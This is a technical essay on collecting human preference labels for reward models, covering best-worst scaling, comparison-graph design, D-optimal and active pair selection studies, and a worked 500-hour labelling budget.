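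Treating the five pairs as ordinary comparisons introduces a small bias, because a pair goes unrecorded only when both its answers fall in the middle. For answers with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the strongest would win 82% of its recorded comparisons with the weakest instead of 80%. An analyst can avoid this bias by adding up the probabilities of the two full rankings that fit the judge's response.

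The main evidence for the method comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), which asked crowdworkers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, the terms were randomly arranged into 6,414 sets of four, with each term in eight different sets, and ten people picked the most positive and most negative term in each set. Both methods used about 64,000 responses. A term's best–worst score was the percentage of times people chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

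When the researchers split the responses in half, the two best–worst scales correlated at 0.98 and the two rating scales at 0.95. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many responses. But each best–worst response requires reading four terms, so best–worst scaling took 12 readings per term to match ten ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ratings would reach 0.98 with about 26 readings per term, while best–worst scaling used 40. Ratings were therefore somewhat more efficient per item read.

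People read a word almost instantly, so counting responses may be fair for this task. Counting readings is more realistic for chatbot answers that take a minute each to read. Even allowing for the extra reading, best–worst scaling had a large advantage on difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", its split-half reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings. This result may be a better guide to how the methods would perform on complicated answers.

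For the same total number of responses, asking more people about existing sets worked about as well as making new ones. This applies to a fixed list of terms, whereas a reward model also needs varied prompts.

### When the rest of the ranking adds nothing

A full ranking is sometimes no more useful to a learner than the best item alone. In *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that has to name the best of k fixed options for each new input. For simple linear classifiers in one dimension, they prove that reaching an error rate of ε can require on the order of k/ε randomly drawn examples, whether each example comes with only the best option or with the results of every comparison. The learner has to find where one option overtakes another as the best, and in the worst case the order of the other options doesn't help.

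The theorem assumes error-free labels. With noisy judges, ranking four answers provides about two and a half times as much information about their scores as picking a favourite. A reward model also needs to score mediocre answers correctly, because the language model will produce many of them during training. The theorem is more relevant to a developer who only wants to pick the best of many finished answers, since comparisons between two poor answers may then be largely wasted.

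Yona and colleagues also found that comparisons can help a learner that chooses which ones to request. The learner can limit its requests to options that compete for first place on similar inputs, and may need fewer comparisons than if it found the best option for each input separately.

### Linking the items

The Bradley–Terry model can place a set of items on one scale if judges' comparisons link them all. Statisticians draw the comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two that judges compare directly. If the graph has two separate parts, there is no way to tell how the parts relate, however many comparisons judges make within each one. Among graphs that link every item, some are far more efficient than others.

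Error variances add along a chain of comparisons, like electrical resistances in series. Suppose judges make 400 comparisons of 20 similar items and compare each item only with its neighbours in a line. Each of the 19 links gets about 21 comparisons, so the estimated gap between neighbours has an error variance of 0.19. Over all 19 links, the gap between the two end items has a variance of 3.6 and a standard error of 1.9. The same calculation for other comparison graphs gives a typical standard error for the gap between two items, averaged over all pairs.

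| Pairs that judges compare | Typical standard error | Comparisons needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| All 190 pairs | 0.44 | 400 |
| Each item with four others, well spread | 0.50 | 520 |
| One central item with each of the others | 0.60 | 760 |
| Each item with two neighbours, in a ring | 0.84 | 1,470 |
| All pairs within two groups of ten, plus one linking pair | 0.86 | 1,550 |
| Each item with its neighbours, in a line | 1.15 | 2,800 |

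*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves how this penalty grows with the number of items, d. With n comparisons, the total squared error grows in proportion to d²/n if judges compare all pairs, compare everything with one central item, or use a sparse but well-spread graph. If the comparisons form a line, a ring or two weakly linked groups, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n in the worst case. Three experiments, each with 140 crowdworkers judging circle areas, ages or distances between cities, broadly agreed with the theory. Estimates were generally most accurate when the comparisons covered all pairs and least accurate when they formed a line.

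Comparing every item with one central item is convenient but relies heavily on the model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) assumes only that the items have a true order and that better items are more likely to win, without a Bradley–Terry curve. Under these assumptions, a connected graph may be insufficient even with unlimited data, especially if it contains a large group of items that judges never compare with each other. A well-spread graph is safer and costs little more than comparing all pairs.

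Rankings create many links at once, but the ranked sets must overlap. In Bramley's studies, each pack of ten contained a different selection of scripts, and many scripts appeared in several packs. Each judge's packs covered the full range of marks. The organisers tried to limit how often one judge saw the same script, but some repetition was unavoidable, and it improved the links.

Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears once and the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. Only shared features, such as length or the use of sources, link the pairs. If every longer answer in the data is also better organised, no number of labels will show whether people prefer length or organisation. The developer therefore needs comparisons that vary these features separately, and can choose them using Fisher information,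 which also describes the precision of a scale.

### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Suppose a list of numbers, x, describes each answer's features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information that a set of pairs provides about the weights:

I = Σ p(1−p) (x_A − x_B)(x_A − x_B)ᵀ

Here p is the probability that A beats B, and the result is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. A D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of this matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights.

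The determinant is larger when the pairs are varied as well as individually informative. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and three evenly matched pairs have differences of (2, 0), (2, 0.2) and (0, 1). If the budget covers two pairs, choosing the first and third makes the determinant 25 times as large as choosing the first and second. The first and second have the largest differences, but both differ mainly in accuracy. Variety also matters when a developer selects a batch of hundreds of pairs before seeing any results, because the pairs that are most informative individually may all differ mainly in the same feature.

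A real reward model learns its own features, so Shen and colleagues use the outputs of its last hidden layer as x and its current predictions as p. Searching every possible batch would take too long, so they calculate how much the determinant would change if each candidate pair had slightly more weight, and select the pairs with the largest effect. This shortcut favours pairs that are unusual in the pool, but it can select two near-copies of the same unusual pair. One version also counts the information from earlier batches, so that it doesn't keep selecting pairs for features those batches already covered.

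One study compared eight methods of choosing which pairs of answers to label, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round began with 500 prompts and ten answers to each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and each method selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. The retrained reward model was then tested on how well it ordered 500 new answers to each test prompt. The two D-optimal methods gave the best and most stable results, and worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods work when human labellers disagree.

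A simpler rule is to label the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50:50. But the prediction may be close to 50:50 either because the model hasn't learned enough or because the answers are equally good. The rule can therefore pick pairs of nearly identical answers, which teach the model almost nothing. It benefited most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, perhaps because answers with equal scores were then less likely to be alike.

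Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, estimate the uncertainty in each score gap and ask an AI judge about the pair whose estimated order is most likely to be wrong. A gap of 1 with a standard error of 1 therefore has the same priority as a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. They report that this method halved the number of comparisons needed to rank machine-written texts. But each text had its own score, so the saving may not carry over to a reward model.

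### Designs fixed before labelling

All of these methods use earlier results to choose new pairs, which can make reliability look too high, as it did in adaptive comparative judgement. A developer can avoid this by choosing all the pairs before labelling starts, using only the texts.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, do this for rankings of K answers. Their algorithm adds up the feature differences over all the pairs in each list of answers, then calculates how often to ask about each list so as to maximise the determinant. Random selection wastes labels when an important feature is rare. If only one list in 1,000 shows whether people like a certain kind of answer, random selection will give that list about one label in 1,000, while an optimal design will use it far more often.

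In simulations with 2,000 questions from Nectar and five answers to each, their method needed 150 rankings to match the accuracy that its closest rival reached with 500. On pairs from Anthropic's data, it needed 300 comparisons, while its closest rivals, including random selection, needed 1,000. But the simulated judges followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, and the score was a weighted sum of known features. The researchers leave applying the method to language-model reward models for future work.

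The method also needs an adjustment if the lists vary in length, because it gives every implied pair full weight and would therefore overvalue long lists. When the answers are similar, multiplying the total for a ranking of four answers by 0.64 and the total for a ranking of nine by 0.34 would correct this.

Designs based on features also favour unusual answers, even when they are unusual for irrelevant reasons, such as garbled text or a rare language. It is sensible to remove those answers first.

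### Savings and failures in 2026

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of a standard method trained on 200,000. Their reward model contains several small networks that each score an answer, and disagreement between the scores indicates where the model is uncertain. The algorithm uses this uncertainty to decide which answers to compare.

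However, choosing which pairs to label explains only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its choices on answers from the original language model, whereas the new one updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices. A small change to the new method's training signal also kept performance from collapsing. The developers extrapolate to a thousandfold saving with a million choices. A larger reward model supplied all the choices and judged the results, so the choices reflected a single set of preferences, with no disagreement between labellers.

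*ActiveUltraFeedback*, a 2026 paper on generating preference data, also reports that choosing pairs by active selection produces significantly better reward models than choosing them by fixed rules. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues for choosing pairs by their expected effect on the finished language model. This seems sensible, since a more accurate reward model is useful only if it improves the language model's answers.

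Other experiments found little or no benefit from active selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Compared with random selection, it barely changed how often automated judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. Active selection did seem to protect one model with 2 billion parameters, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

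Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which picked the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. Shen and colleagues had found that choosing the largest gaps was worse than D-optimal selection, so this method's failure doesn't rule out better ones. The extra computing time also matters less if people supply the labels, because a few minutes of computing may cost less than one minute of a labeller's time.

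*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly tested its methods on simulated control tasks with error-free labels, where active selection often helped. With labels from real crowdworkers, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. None of them learned very well from those labels either, so the result may be due more to the labels than to how they were selected. Still, savings found with simulated judges may not carry over to real judges, who disagree with one another.

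A developer who tries active selection can partly correct for uneven sampling by giving every pair a known chance of selection. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to make such a correction when ranking whole language models. The correction works only if every relevant pair has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pairs doesn't meet this condition.

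### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has 500 hours of labelling to spend on a reward model for a general chatbot. With the times assumed earlier for quick decisions, comparing a pair takes 3 minutes, ranking three answers takes 4.8 minutes and ranking four takes 6.8. The developer has plenty of prompts and can generate as many answers as needed.

The first 70 hours go on a random test set. Labellers judge one random pair of answers to each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the size suggested earlier, which takes 50 hours. For 200 of those pairs, a second person also chooses, which takes 10 hours and measures agreement to within about 3 percentage points. The original labellers spend the remaining 10 hours judging 200 of their own pairs again a few weeks later. Comparing how often labellers disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices shows roughly how much disagreement is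 noise and how much is lasting differences in taste.

A pilot takes another 30 hours, enough for 300 pairs and about 130 rankings of four. It is meant to replace the assumed times with measured ones and show whether labellers make more mistakes when they rank.

That leaves 400 hours for training data. The best format depends on τ², the variation between prompts in what people value, relative to v, the error variance from one pairwise choice. The next table shows how many pairwise choices on fresh prompts would be as useful as each plan.

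| Format | Prompts covered | No variation (τ² = 0) | Small (τ² = 0.1v) | Moderate (τ² = 0.5v) | Large (τ² = v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Rankings of 3 | 5,000 | 11,700 | 10,400 | 8,100 | 7,000 |
| Rankings of 4 | 3,500 | 13,500 | 10,800 | 7,000 | 5,600 |
| Rankings of 9 | 1,300 | 15,800 | 7,800 | 3,300 | 2,400 |

Rankings of nine are best only if τ² is below about 0.02v. Rankings of four are best from there to 0.14v, rankings of three up to 0.53v, and pairs beyond that. The pilot is too small to measure τ² well, so rankings of three are a reasonable choice. They provide at least 74% as much information as the best format in every column, while pairs can fall to 51% and rankings of nine to 30%.

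The developer should spend the labelling hours for the training set on new prompts instead of second labels. Having two people judge the same pair doubles the labelling time, but with moderate variation between prompts, their two labels are worth only 1.5 choices on new prompts. Even with no variation, the second label is worth no more than a label on a new prompt. Second labels belong in the test set, where the developer can use them to measure disagreement.

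The work should also be spread over many people. If 43 labellers each spend ten hours on the pilot and the training data, no one person's tastes will have much influence. Another 14 people could each spend five hours on the test set, so that it measures how well the reward model predicts the choices of people it hasn't learned from.

For each prompt, the developer could generate ten answers and use a fixed design to select three that differ in useful ways. This takes no labelling time and doesn't depend on earlier results. Selecting answers based on the reward model's predictions is more speculative. To test it, the developer could spend 100 of the 400 hours labelling answers selected this way and another 100 labelling randomly chosen answers, then train a model on each set. But if the two models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about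 one percentage point, so this comparison would detect only a fairly large benefit.

Different reading or decision times would change the plan. If each prompt includes an article that takes ten minutes to read, a ranking of four provides about 50% more information per hour than pairs, even with moderate variation between prompts. If decisions take two minutes instead of half a minute, pairs provide about 20% more information per hour than rankings of three at the same level of variation. Pairs would also be a better choice if labellers ranked carelessly. Answers that differ greatly in quality would reduce the information from every format.

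With an AI judge, the developer could label far more prompts than human labelling hours allow, but the judge's biases would affect all the labels. It would make sense to spend most of the human hours on the test set and on the kinds of answer where people and the AI judge disagree.
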